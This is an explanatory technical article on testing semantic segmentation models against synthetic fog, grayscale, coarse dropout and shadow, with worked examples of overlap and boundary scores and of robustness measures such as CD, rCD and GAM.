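# Robustness of Image Segmentation to Fog, Grayscale, Dropout and Shadow

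## Image segmentation, its scores and changes in appearance

Image segmentation is the computer vision task of dividing an image into meaningful regions. In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel a class from a fixed list, such as road and pavement, tumour and healthy tissue, or diseased leaf and background. Engineers use these models in self-driving cars and medical imaging, and plant scientists use them to estimate how much of a crop a disease has damaged.

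Segmentation models lose accuracy when an image looks different although the scene is the same, as happens with fog, shadow or the loss of colour. To audit this weakness, researchers alter test images in known ways, measure how far the model's scores fall, and then try to repair the worst cases. Chaurakoti and Kar (2026), in *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, did this for photographs of diseased plants. Removing only the colour from their test images lowered one model's main score by more than a third.

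### From pixels to labels

A colour image enters the model as an array of $H \times W \times 3$ numbers: height, width, and the three values for red, green and blue. The model returns $C$ numbers for each pixel, one per class. A softmax function turns these raw scores $a_1, \dots, a_C$ into positive values that add up to one,

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(a_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp(a_j)},$$

and the pixel usually takes the class with the largest value. The resulting map of labels is the predicted mask.

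Training requires images for which people have already drawn the correct mask. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, which Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, use for their own model. For an image of $N$ pixels it comes to

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log\frac{1}{p_n(t_n)}.$$

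Here $t_n$ is the correct class of pixel $n$, and $p_n(t_n)$ is the softmax value that the model gives to that class. The formula does not use the values for the other classes. A pixel adds about 0.1 to the sum if its correct class receives 0.9, and 2.3 if it receives 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. The loss covers only the training images, so if lesions there are nearly always brown on green, a model can reach a low loss by relying on colour.

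Drawing masks by hand is slow, so developers supplement a small set of them by augmentation, training on altered copies of the images. Augmentation has been part of the field since Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) trained U-Net on only 30 annotated microscope images, which they warped at random so that the network would tolerate deformed tissue.

### U-Net, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer

U-Net is a convolutional network, which means it slides small filters over the image, each combining the values in a small neighbourhood. Its contracting path repeatedly halves the resolution, which gathers context but loses precise position. Its expanding path then restores the resolution. At each step, the expanding path also receives a copy of the features that the contracting path computed at the same scale, and these copies carry the fine detail the network needs to place an outline.

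*Encoder-Decoder with Atrous Separable Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepLabV3+, which is also convolutional but spaces out the points its filters sample so that they cover a wider area. This is called atrous convolution. In one dimension it is $y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r k]\,w[k]$, where $r$ is the spacing. At $r = 1$ it is an ordinary convolution; at $r = 6$ a three-by-three filter spans thirteen positions along each axis instead of three. DeepLabV3+ uses several spacings in parallel to collect context at several scales. A small decoder then merges the result with finer features from early in the network, mainly to sharpen the edges of objects.

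*SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a transformer model. It cuts the image into patches of about four by four pixels and applies self-attention, which turns each patch's features into a weighted mixture of features from across the whole image, so distant parts of a scene can influence one another directly. The encoder produces features at four resolutions, and a light decoder of fully connected layers combines them into a mask at a quarter of the original height and width.

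All three are several years old, and the field has since moved towards foundation models, which developers train once on very large collections and then adapt. *REBASE* (2026) describes the development from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), trained on more than a billion masks, to SAM 2 and SAM 3. These models outline objects without naming their class, so semantic segmentation needs an additional decoder. The older designs remain competitive with that arrangement. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with 19 classes, Landgraf and colleagues list a mean intersection over union (a score defined below) of 79.6% for DeepLabV3+ and 82.4% for both the largest SegFormer and their own model, which is built on SAM 2's encoder.

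Chaurakoti and Kar compared all three designs on plant images, passing each design's mask to a diffusion model, a network that cleans up a rough mask by removing noise in steps. After five passes through the training data, the U-Net and DeepLabV3+ versions scored around 0.70 and the SegFormer versions only 0.50 to 0.52. They kept the U-Net and DeepLabV3+ versions, which are convolutional. After so little training, SegFormer's lower scores probably reflect how quickly it trains as much as how well it can segment leaves.

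### Scoring a mask

For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels that carry the class in both the prediction and the truth, $FP_c$ the number that carry it only in the prediction, and $FN_c$ the number that carry it only in the truth. Intersection over union (IoU) and its mean over classes (mIoU) are

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \mathrm{IoU}_c.$$

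The Dice score counts the overlap twice:

$$\mathrm{Dice}_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}_c}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}_c}.$$

For a single class, Dice adds no information to IoU because it ranks segmentations in the same order, with scores that are equal or higher. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that Dice is identical to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

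Boundary-F1 applies the F1 idea to outlines alone. Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin (2013), in *What is a good evaluation measure for semantic segmentation?*, adapted it from the evaluation of unlabelled segmentations. Let $B$ be the outline pixels of the true region, $\hat{B}$ those of the predicted region, and $\theta$ a tolerance in pixels. Precision $P_b$ is the share of $\hat{B}$ that lies within $\theta$ of $B$, recall $R_b$ is the share of $B$ that lies within $\theta$ of $\hat{B}$, and

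$$\text{Boundary-F1} = \frac{2\,P_b\,R_b}{P_b + R_b}.$$

IoU and Boundary-F1 can differ widely for the same prediction. Suppose a 200 by 200 pixel image contains one square lesion, 100 pixels on a side, and the predicted square is the right size but sits two pixels too far right and two too far down. The squares share 98 × 98 = 9,604 pixels and together cover 10,396, so the lesion's IoU is 0.924. The background's IoU is 29,604 / 30,396 = 0.974, so mIoU is 0.949. Each outline has 396 pixels. With a tolerance of one pixel, only six pixels on each outline match, all near the two points where the outlines cross, so the lesion's Boundary-F1 is 6/396, or about 0.02.

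| Shift, right and down | mIoU | Dice, lesion | Boundary-F1, tolerance 1 pixel | Boundary-F1, tolerance 2.1 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.974 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 pixels | 0.949 | 0.960 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 4 pixels | 0.902 | 0.922 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The wider tolerance in the last column is 0.75% of the image diagonal, the value that Csurka and colleagues chose. A shift of two pixels scores as either a near-total failure or nearly perfect, depending on the tolerance. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, found a similarly abrupt change when they damaged real masks by controlled amounts. A small increase in the error could take the boundary score from 1 to 0. They also explain why overlap scores react so little. An object's area grows with the square of its size, while its outline grows only in proportion to its size, so the same error at the edge lowers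 a large object's score far less. When two people separately outlined a refrigerator and a wing with less than a hundredth of the refrigerator's area, their outlines disagreed by similar distances, but the IoU between the two versions was 0.97 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing.

Chaurakoti and Kar's plant study uses a very strict tolerance of one pixel. Cheng and colleagues cite an older finding that human outlines of the same object seldom differ by more than 1% of the image diagonal, which is about seven pixels in a 512 by 512 image. A careful second annotator could therefore score poorly on the plant study's measure, so its Boundary-F1 values of 0.22 to 0.27 do not show that the masks are useless. These values can be used to compare models or conditions under the same tolerance, but not to compare the results with those of other studies. *MeshMetrics* (2025) also notes that overlap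 scores are easy to compute consistently from masks, whereas distance-based scores involve several computational steps that software packages can handle differently.

Even so, outlines should be scored separately. Csurka and colleagues show predictions from two methods with almost the same IoU (78.6 and 78.9) but very different Boundary-F1 (19.7 and 48.7). In the plant study, retraining a DeepLabV3+ hybrid with an extra loss term for outlines raised Boundary-F1 from 0.076 to 0.219 but mIoU only from 0.704 to 0.711. In *Metrics reloaded* (2022), Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues recommend, as a general rule, reporting an overlap score together with a boundary score.

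### Perturbations, attacks and changes of domain

A perturbation, which many papers call a "corruption", is a change to an image's appearance that leaves the correct labels unchanged. Its severity is its strength, set by parameters such as the density of a synthetic fog. Geometric changes, such as bending or tilting the image, also count as perturbations if the true mask is bent or tilted in the same way.

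Because the labels stay fixed, a tester can score the same model on the original scenes and on perturbed versions of them, and any difference in score must come from the change in appearance.

An adversarial attack also leaves the labels alone, but the attacker designs the change against a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, and corruptions $c$ drawn from a set meant to approximate what cameras meet in the world, robustness to corruption is an average,

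$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

while adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small added pattern $\delta$ within a budget $b$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x + \delta) = y).$$

Attackers look for a network's weak points, unlike corruptions such as fog. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (Agnihotri et al., 2025) measured robustness to both attacks and corruptions on 76 segmentation models. Attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 made almost all of the models fail completely. Under a milder kind of attack, robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions were correlated, but not strongly, so a good result on one test is a poor substitute for testing the other.

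A change of domain is an even less controlled comparison, because it brings new places, new cameras and sometimes new classes. Chaurakoti and Kar took models they had retrained on perturbed images and applied them, without further training, to two other farm datasets. On close-up images of wheat rust, the best model scored an mIoU of 0.52, against about 0.72 on its original dataset. The task was still to find diseased tissue, but the crop, the resolution and the way of taking pictures had all changed. Without an unaltered version of each image for comparison, the effects of these changes can't be separated. On overhead images of crops and weeds, the best score was 0.11. Much of that drop has little to do with appearance, since the models had learned to mark disease and the new masks distinguished crop from weed.

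Terminology varies between papers. Landgraf and colleagues, for instance, count synthetic fog on Cityscapes as "out-of-domain", but by the definition above it is a perturbation, because the streets and labels are unchanged.

### From classifiers to segmentation

Researchers had tested image classifiers on blurred and noisy pictures for some years before Hendrycks and Dietterich turned the practice into a standard benchmark. They applied 15 types of corruption, from the categories of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection for object recognition. Each type came at five levels of severity, which made 75 test conditions. (They reserved the word "perturbation" for slighter changes, used to check whether a prediction stays stable.)

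Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, extended the method to segmentation. They considered the existing corruptions too unrealistic and added camera noise that is stronger in dark areas, the blur of real lenses, and lens distortion. They applied 19 types of corruption in all to images from Cityscapes and two datasets of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC 2012 and ADE20K, producing almost 400,000 test images. They found that more accurate versions of DeepLabV3+ were usually more robust as well.

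Xie and colleagues soon adopted the tests. They reported that fog, averaged over its severities, lowered the largest SegFormer's score on Cityscapes from 82.4 to 78.5, while the DeepLabV3+ variant with the best clean score fell from 78.6 to 64.1. The two models differ in size, training and design, so the comparison does not show that self-attention alone made the difference. But Agnihotri and colleagues later found the same advantage for transformers across a much larger set of models.

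Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, and Kamann and Rother defined robustness as performance on corrupted data after training on clean data. Their scores therefore measure how well a model handles changes it was not trained on. If an audit includes retraining the model on the perturbations it tested, the new score instead measures how well the model handles changes its developers already know about.

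The auditor works in a fixed order, first producing the altered images and recording the model's score on the unaltered ones (the clean score). Subtracting the score under each perturbation from the clean score gives the drop, and sorting the perturbations by drop gives a failure ranking. After looking for the cause of each large drop, the auditor retrains the model on images altered by the top-ranked perturbations (targeted augmentation) and measures the remaining gap between the new clean and perturbed scores. The auditor then uses real fog and shadow to check the synthetic versions, and images with two or more perturbations to check the ranking, which considered each perturbation separately. The final step is to consider a certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, that the output or the score will hold over a defined set of changes.

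## Producing the test images

To produce test images, an auditor writes a formula for each perturbation, chooses numbers for its severity and applies it to every image in the test set. These numbers matter as much as the perturbation's name, because "fog" can mean a haze over distant buildings or a grey sheet over the whole picture, and a model may segment one accurately and fail on the other. Chaurakoti and Kar applied their perturbations one at a time under fixed conditions, but their paper doesn't specify the software or severity settings, and they share the code only on request. Another laboratory could therefore repeat the procedure without being able to reproduce the images.

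In the formulas below, $I$ is a pixel's original value in one colour channel, from 0 to 255, and $I'$ is its new value.

### Fog with depth

Droplets of fog scatter away part of the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The standard model of daytime fog has one term for each effect:

$$I' = I\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

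$A$ is the colour of the fog and $d$ is the distance from the camera in metres. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient $\beta$ is the severity parameter. The exponential comes from assuming that the fog is uniform, so every metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light.

With $\beta = 0.01$ per metre, an object 50 m away has $t = e^{-0.5} = 0.61$, and one 200 m away has $t = e^{-2} = 0.14$. Suppose the fog has the value $A = 200$, and a dark car with the value 40 stands on a road with the value 140. At 50 m the car becomes 103 and the road 164. At 200 m they become 178 and 192. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 61 at 50 m and to 14 at 200 m. Fog multiplies the difference between two objects at the same distance by exactly $t$, because $A$ cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

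Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to make Foggy Cityscapes, a foggy copy of the Cityscapes street scenes. They express severity as visibility, the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, which works out at $2.996/\beta$. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, so $\beta$ has to be at least 0.003. They rendered five densities:

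| $\beta$ per metre | Visibility | $t$ at 1 m | $t$ at 50 m | $t$ at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.995 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.94 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

Finding $d$ for every pixel is the hard part. Cityscapes includes stereo pairs of pictures, and an object's shift between the left and right picture gives its depth, but the resulting depth maps have large holes and many errors. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues first compare each pixel with its match in the other picture and discard the depth if the colours disagree. They then divide the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treat each patch as a flat surface. If at least 60% of a patch's pixels have a usable depth, the program fits a plane to them. Otherwise, the patch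 gets the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. The planes fill the holes and replace any depth that is off by more than 50 m. From the repaired map, the program computes distance and then $t$, which it smooths with a filter that follows the edges in the colour image. It also estimates $A$ from the image.

Even with good depth data, the fog often looks wrong, because most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky and the formula leaves their sharp shadows and strong sunlight in place. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes in which the program had taken the fog colour from a pixel of sky. That left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images, including 52 of the 500 in the validation set. An auditor who applies the same filter gets more believable fog but a much smaller test set, in which a rare class such as trains may hardly appear.

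The smoothing filter wrongly copies colour patterns, such as the markings on a wall, into the density of the fog. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* by also guiding the filter with the segmentation labels, so that the fog changes sharply at the boundaries between objects. This makes sense for training images, but it carries a small risk in test images, because the correct outlines help shape the fog and a model might pick up on them.

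The formula also leaves out banks and wisps of fog, because $\beta$ is constant across the scene. It is a daytime model, because a single $A$ for the whole image cannot represent street lamps or headlights glowing in fog at night.

### Fog without depth

Most photo collections have no depth maps, so common software does without them. For ImageNet-C, their benchmark of corrupted ImageNet pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich drew fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a cloud-like pattern by filling in an ever finer grid with ever smaller random variations. Each image gets its own cloud. The Python package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of their code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the code adds a cloud $P$ to the image with weight $c$ and then scales the sum back into range. If the brightest value in the image is 1, this comes to

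$$I' = \frac{I + cP}{1 + c} = I\,t + P\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

This resembles the physical formula, but $t$ is the same at every pixel, regardless of distance. For images more than 64 pixels wide, $c$ rises from 1.5 at the mildest severity to 3 at the worst, so $t$ falls from 0.40 to 0.25. In physical fog with $\beta = 0.01$, transmission drops to 0.40 only at a distance of 92 m. A pedestrian five metres from the camera would keep 95% of their contrast in that fog, but loses at least 60% of it here.

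The fog settings do not change evenly from one severity level to the next. Levels three and four have the same $c$ and differ only in how rough the cloud is. The values also depend on image size. At level three, $t$ is 0.29 for a large image and 0.50 for one 64 pixels wide. YAMLE's fog function accepts only square images with a side that is a power of two, so anyone using street scenes of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has to change the code and should report how they changed it.

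Albumentations, a Python library for image augmentation, has two kinds of fog. The older one, RandomFog, overlays semi-transparent circles at random positions. Albumentations gives the blend as $(1-\alpha)$ times the original pixel plus $\alpha$ times the fog colour. Where ten circles with an opacity $\alpha$ of 0.08 overlap, $0.92^{10} = 0.43$ of the original remains. RandomFog then blurs the result by an amount that depends on the image size. A test with RandomFog therefore measures the combined effect of fog and blur, and a lower Boundary-F1 might come from the blur alone.

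The other function, AtmosphericFog, uses the physical formula, but it assigns depth based only on a pixel's position in the image. By default, the top is far away and the bottom is near, which is a fair guess for an open road. But a tree beside the camera gets thicker fog towards its crown even though all of it is equally close, and in a close-up of a leaf the assigned depth is meaningless.

Dai and colleagues wanted to thicken the fog in real photographs of foggy streets but had no depth data for them, so they assumed a constant transmission $t$ across each image. Distant parts of the scene hardly changed because they were already close to the colour of the fog. Nearby things, such as a red car, turned paler regardless of how near they were. The team set $t$ to the average of $e^{-\beta d}$ over the distances that occur in Cityscapes. An auditor can use the same average to match fog made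 without depth data to physical fog. If half the pixels are 50 m away and half are 200 m away, fog with $\beta = 0.01$ has an average transmission of 0.37. Applying 0.37 to every pixel makes the overall loss of contrast about right, but the near half loses too much and the far half too little.

The difference is even larger for plant photographs. At a distance of one metre, even the densest fog in the table leaves 94% of the contrast. A synthetic fog that seriously degrades a close-up of a leaf probably resembles a misted lens more than weather. Only real photographs can show how well any of these versions predicts results in real fog.

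### Grayscale

The usual conversion to grayscale replaces the three colour values of a pixel with a weighted sum,

$$Y = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B,$$

and copies $Y$ into all three channels, because the model still expects three. Green has the largest weight since human eyes are most sensitive to it. OpenCV and Pillow, two standard image libraries, both use these weights.

Two colours that look nothing alike can end up as the same grey. Take a leaf green of (60, 140, 40) and a lesion brown of (150, 90, 60):

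$$Y_{\text{leaf}} = 17.9 + 82.2 + 4.6 = 104.7, \qquad Y_{\text{lesion}} = 44.9 + 52.8 + 6.8 = 104.5.$$

Both round to 105, so the lesion disappears if it differs from the leaf only in colour. In a real photograph, some texture, a darker rim or a change in gloss usually remains, and the model has to rely on that.

The gray values depend on how the three channels are combined. A plain average gives 80 for the leaf and 100 for the lesion, a visible difference. Taking the largest of the three values gives 140 and 150, which halves the difference. Two auditors who both report "grayscale" may have run tests of different difficulty, so a report should state the conversion along with the score.

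Complete grayscale has no severity setting. An auditor who wants one can mix the grey image with the original,

$$I' = (1 - s)\,I + s\,Y,$$

and raise $s$ from 0 to 1. At $s = 0.5$ the leaf is about (82, 122, 72) and the lesion (127, 97, 82), still clearly green and brown. Grayscale is not among the 15 main corruptions of ImageNet-C. The nearest thing in the code is an extra corruption called "saturate", whose first two levels cut the strength of the colours to 30% and 10%. Its other three levels make the colours stronger, so an average over all five says little about the loss of colour.

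The grayscale formula only roughly approximates real cameras. For example, a security camera in night mode records near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, so the leaf could appear much brighter than the lesion where the formula gives both the same brightness. The grayscale test is better understood as measuring how much a model relies on colour than as simulating a particular device.

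### Coarse dropout

Coarse dropout hides rectangular blocks of the image. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the blocks and 0 elsewhere, and a fill value $f$,

$$I' = (1 - M)\,I + M f.$$

Severity depends on how much of the image the blocks cover and on their size. If none overlap, eight blocks of 64 by 64 pixels cover an eighth of a 512 by 512 image, as do 512 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The model can easily segment across the small holes because the same leaf is visible on all sides of them, whereas a large block can hide a whole lesion. The auditor should also decide whether to place the blocks before or after resizing the image for the model, because a 64-pixel block on an image 2,048 pixels wide shrinks to 16 pixels when the image is resized to a width of 512.

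Coarse dropout often fills blocks of the image with black, which isn't a neutral input. Before an image enters a network, developers usually subtract the average colour of the training data and divide by its standard deviation. With the standard ImageNet values, black becomes −2.1 in the red channel, so the block is an extreme input with four sharp edges. The average colour becomes zero and disturbs the network less, while random noise adds its own texture. Some of the damage from coarse dropout can therefore come from how the block looks rather than what it hides.

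None of these fills looks much like a real obstruction. A twig or another leaf in front of the plant has its own shape, texture and correct label. *ShadowCast* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about Cutout and Random Erasing, two related training methods that remove blocks regardless of what the scene contains.

The choice with the largest effect on the score is what to do about the hidden pixels. Take again the 200 by 200 pixel image with a square lesion 100 pixels on a side, and let a block of 40 by 40 pixels cover part of the lesion's interior. Two models label every visible pixel correctly. Model A marks the hidden area as background, and model B continues the lesion across it. Their mIoU depends on the scoring rule:

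| Treatment of the 1,600 hidden pixels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score them against the original label | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Leave them out | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relabel them as background | 1.000 | 0.895 |

Keeping the original labels also tests how well a model guesses what lies behind the block. This ability is useful for estimating the diseased area of a partly covered leaf, but a block may hide a small lesion completely, and then no model could detect it. Leaving the block's pixels out of the score tests only whether the block disrupts the predictions around it. Segmentation benchmarks already support this. In their collection of real foggy scenes, Sakaridis and colleagues label pixels without a usable class "void", and the scoring program skips them. Relabelling the block as background rewards a model for labelling only what is visible, but it changes the correct answer, so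 the result no longer measures the effect of a perturbation in the sense used so far.

It is easy to compute the score twice, once with the original labels and once without the hidden pixels. The difference shows how much of the drop comes from the hidden area. For Boundary-F1, the auditor also has to leave out any outline that runs through a block and avoid counting the block's edge as a new outline. Chaurakoti and Kar do not say which rule they used, so their score under coarse dropout could reflect confusion around the blocks, missing information inside them, or both.

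### Shadow

A simple synthetic shadow multiplies every value inside a region by a factor $k$ below 1,

$$I' = k\,I,$$

and leaves the rest of the image alone. At $k = 0.5$ the leaf green from the earlier example becomes (30, 70, 20) and the lesion brown (75, 45, 30). Contrast halves, but the proportions between the channels stay the same. Fog behaves differently, because it adds light of its own. The leaf's green value is 2.3 times its red value in the original and in shadow, but only about 1.4 times in fog with a transmission of 0.61 and a fog value of 200. A model that relies on the balance between colours might therefore withstand this kind of shadow and still fail in fog.

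By default, RandomShadow in Albumentations darkens one or two random five-sided polygons, placed only in the lower half of the image. That suits a camera on a car, where the lower half is road. In a close-up of a plant, however, a lesion near the top would never fall in shadow, so the auditor should extend the region to the whole image. The intensity setting is also easy to misread, because a larger number means a darker shadow in RandomShadow, whereas Yoon and colleagues use a factor like $k$, between 0.5 and 0.8, where a larger number means a lighter shadow.

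Random polygons have no connection with the objects in the picture. Yoon and colleagues note that the usual shadow augmentations ignore which things in the scene could cast a shadow. Their own method, ShadowCast, places shadows beside buildings and trees in aerial images. Real shadows share a direction and often start at the foot of an object, so a model may have learned to expect them there, which would not help it with a dark polygon in the middle of a road.

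A polygon that changes brightness from one pixel to the next also has a harder edge than a real shadow, and a model could mistake that edge for the border of a lesion. The sun spans about half a degree of the sky, so the edge of a real shadow is a gradient roughly a hundredth as wide as the distance to the object casting it. A leaf one metre above another, for example, casts a shadow with an edge about a centimetre wide.

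Real shade also changes colour. A surface shaded from the sun still receives light from the blue sky, so its red value falls proportionally more than its blue value. The auditor can imitate this by using a different factor for each channel. With illustrative factors of 0.40 for red, 0.45 for green and 0.55 for blue, the lesion becomes (60, 41, 33), and its ratio of red to blue falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. A test that uses a single factor for all channels would miss any weakness to this colour shift.

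Two more simplifications affect how dark the shadow is. If the polygon falls on ground that is already in shade, the program darkens it again, although a real object cannot block sunlight that is already blocked. The program also scales stored pixel values, which are not proportional to light. On the usual curve, half the stored value corresponds to about 22% of the light, so $k = 0.5$ makes a darker shadow than halving the light would. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that the fog formula also assumes values proportional to light, and that correcting for this requires a number, gamma, which is unknown for Cityscapes.

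### Checks before scoring

Depthless fog, coarse dropout and shadow all involve random choices. If two models are tested on different random blocks, part of the difference in their scores is due to chance. The auditor should fix the random seed, preferably with a separate seed for each image so that the result does not depend on the order in which the files load. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C fixes its randomness for this reason, so anyone who regenerates the images gets the same ones. One seed is enough for a fair comparison between models. Repeating the test with several seeds shows how much the score depends on where the blocks or shadows fall.

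A seed reproduces the same images only when the software is also the same. GitHub user huuquan1994 reported that RandomFog gave completely different results in versions 1.4.6 and 2.0.4 of Albumentations, with the same opacity and intensity range. The safest record is the finished images, stored with the version number and every setting.

The file format can also affect the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each one has slight compression damage in addition to its named corruption. An auditor can avoid this by using a lossless format such as PNG. If the test images are JPEGs, the auditor should compress the unaltered images in the same way before measuring the model's clean score. Otherwise, the drop in score will include the effect of the compression.

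Setting the severity to zero is a quick test of the code. With $\beta = 0$, $s = 0$, $k = 1$ or no blocks, the program should return the original pixels exactly. If the score still changes, something else in the procedure is altering the images.

Fog, grayscale, dropout and shadow don't move anything in the picture, so the mask files should be identical before and after. For a geometric change, the program that moves the mask must copy the nearest label instead of averaging neighbours, because averaging classes 1 and 3 would produce class 2, which may be an unrelated class.

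Finally, a person should still be able to label the perturbed images. An image with synthetic fog keeps the labels of the clear picture, even where the fog has erased the object. At $\beta = 0.06$, a difference of 100 steps on the 255-step scale between an object and its surroundings shrinks to less than one step at about 77 m. Beyond that distance the object is practically absent from the image, but the mask still includes it. Dai and colleagues also describe fine labelling of real scenes in dense fog as very difficult. Grayscale can similarly hide lesions on a leaf if they have no texture.

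To check this, the auditor can ask someone who has not seen the originals to outline a sample of the perturbed images, and score those outlines the same way as the model's. If the person's score falls as far as the model's, the perturbation has removed information the task requires, and the model's drop is weak evidence of a fault in it. The auditor can then lower the severity or leave out the affected pixels when scoring. Sakaridis and colleagues left out pixels for another purpose, scoring foggy scenes separately by distance from the camera and ignoring all pixels outside each range.

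The same researchers asked paid workers to choose the clearer of two foggy images. To check that the workers were careful, each task included two pairs with a known answer, in which one version had less fog. The researchers kept only the 83% of tasks in which the worker got both of these pairs right.

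## Measuring the damage and ranking the perturbations

To measure the damage, the auditor scores one trained model, with its weights fixed, on the unaltered test images and on copies that each contain a single perturbation. If $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean score and $S_p$ is the score under perturbation $p$, the drop is

$$\Delta_p = S_{\text{clean}} - S_p.$$

The resizing, the scoring code and any decision thresholds also have to stay the same, so the clean score should come from the same test run as the perturbed scores. In *ROSE-SAM3*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven segmentation methods on aerial images under six corruptions. The differences between clean and corrupted scores for two of these methods, CorrCLIP and ActiveSAM, are not believable measures of damage. For CorrCLIP, they list a clean mIoU of 40.7% from an earlier publication and a corrupted average of 23.8%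 from their own tests. For ActiveSAM, which they ran themselves, the corrupted average (50.0%) is higher than the clean score (47.9%).

### Relative, reference-based and worst-case measures

A model that scores 0.80 on clean images has more to lose than one that scores 0.40. Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, therefore emphasise what they call relative robustness,

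$$\gamma^r_p = 1 - \frac{\Delta_p}{S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The relative drop, $\Delta_p / S_{\text{clean}}$, divides every drop for one model by the same number, so it ranks the perturbations in the same order as the plain drop. It is useful for comparing two models, or two scores such as mIoU and Boundary-F1. But a model with a small relative drop can still be inaccurate. Among the models that Schiappa and colleagues tested on outlining individual objects, Painter had the highest relative robustness and the lowest accuracy.

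Kamann and Rother instead compare each model with a reference model. They define degradation as $D = 1 - \text{mIoU}$ and add it up over the severity levels $s$ of a corruption $c$. The corruption degradation (CD) of a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_s D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_s D_{s,c}^{\text{ref}}},$$

and the relative version (rCD) first subtracts each model's degradation on clean images:

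$$\mathrm{rCD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_s \left(D_{s,c}^f - D_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_s \left(D_{s,c}^{\text{ref}} - D_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\right)}.$$

Values below 100% mean that the model did better than the reference. The table shows both formulas applied to their Cityscapes results for two versions of DeepLabV3+. One uses a large feature extractor, Xception-71, and has a clean mIoU of 78.6%. The other, the reference, uses a small one, MobileNet-V2, and has a clean mIoU of 72.0%.

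| Corruption | mIoU, Xception-71 | mIoU, MobileNet-V2 | Drop, Xception-71 | CD | rCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 18.8 | 13.7 | 59.8 | 94% | 103% |
| Fog | 64.1 | 47.4 | 14.5 | 68% | 59% |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 70.5 | 2.2 | 80% | 147% |

CD and rCD are unsuitable for ranking failures. The larger model loses only 2.2 points to lens blur, yet lens blur ranks as more damaging than fog on both measures, because the reference model lost even less to lens blur and much more to fog. The rCD is also unstable when the reference model loses very little, which is why Kamann and Rother left lens blur out of their averages. In one of their comparisons, a model's rCD for lens blur reached 1,118% because the reference model had lost less than one point.

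CD and rCD can also lead to different conclusions about which models are robust. Among six models outside the DeepLabV3+ family, those with better clean scores mostly had better CD, but their rCD was slightly worse. They segmented corrupted images better, but their scores dropped more between clean and corrupted images.

For a single summary number, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the worst score over all corruptions at one severity level. This is the Generalization Ability Measure (GAM):

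$$\mathrm{GAM}_s = \min_c\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{s,c}.$$

GAM suits a user who needs to know worst-case performance, but it depends on which perturbations the tester includes. In Chaurakoti and Kar's plant study, for example, the lowest mIoU was 0.448, under grayscale. Without grayscale, the lowest would have been 0.625, under fog. The 15 corruptions behind the published GAM values include fog but not grayscale, dropout or shadow, so a tester who used only that list would have missed three of the plant study's four worst perturbations.

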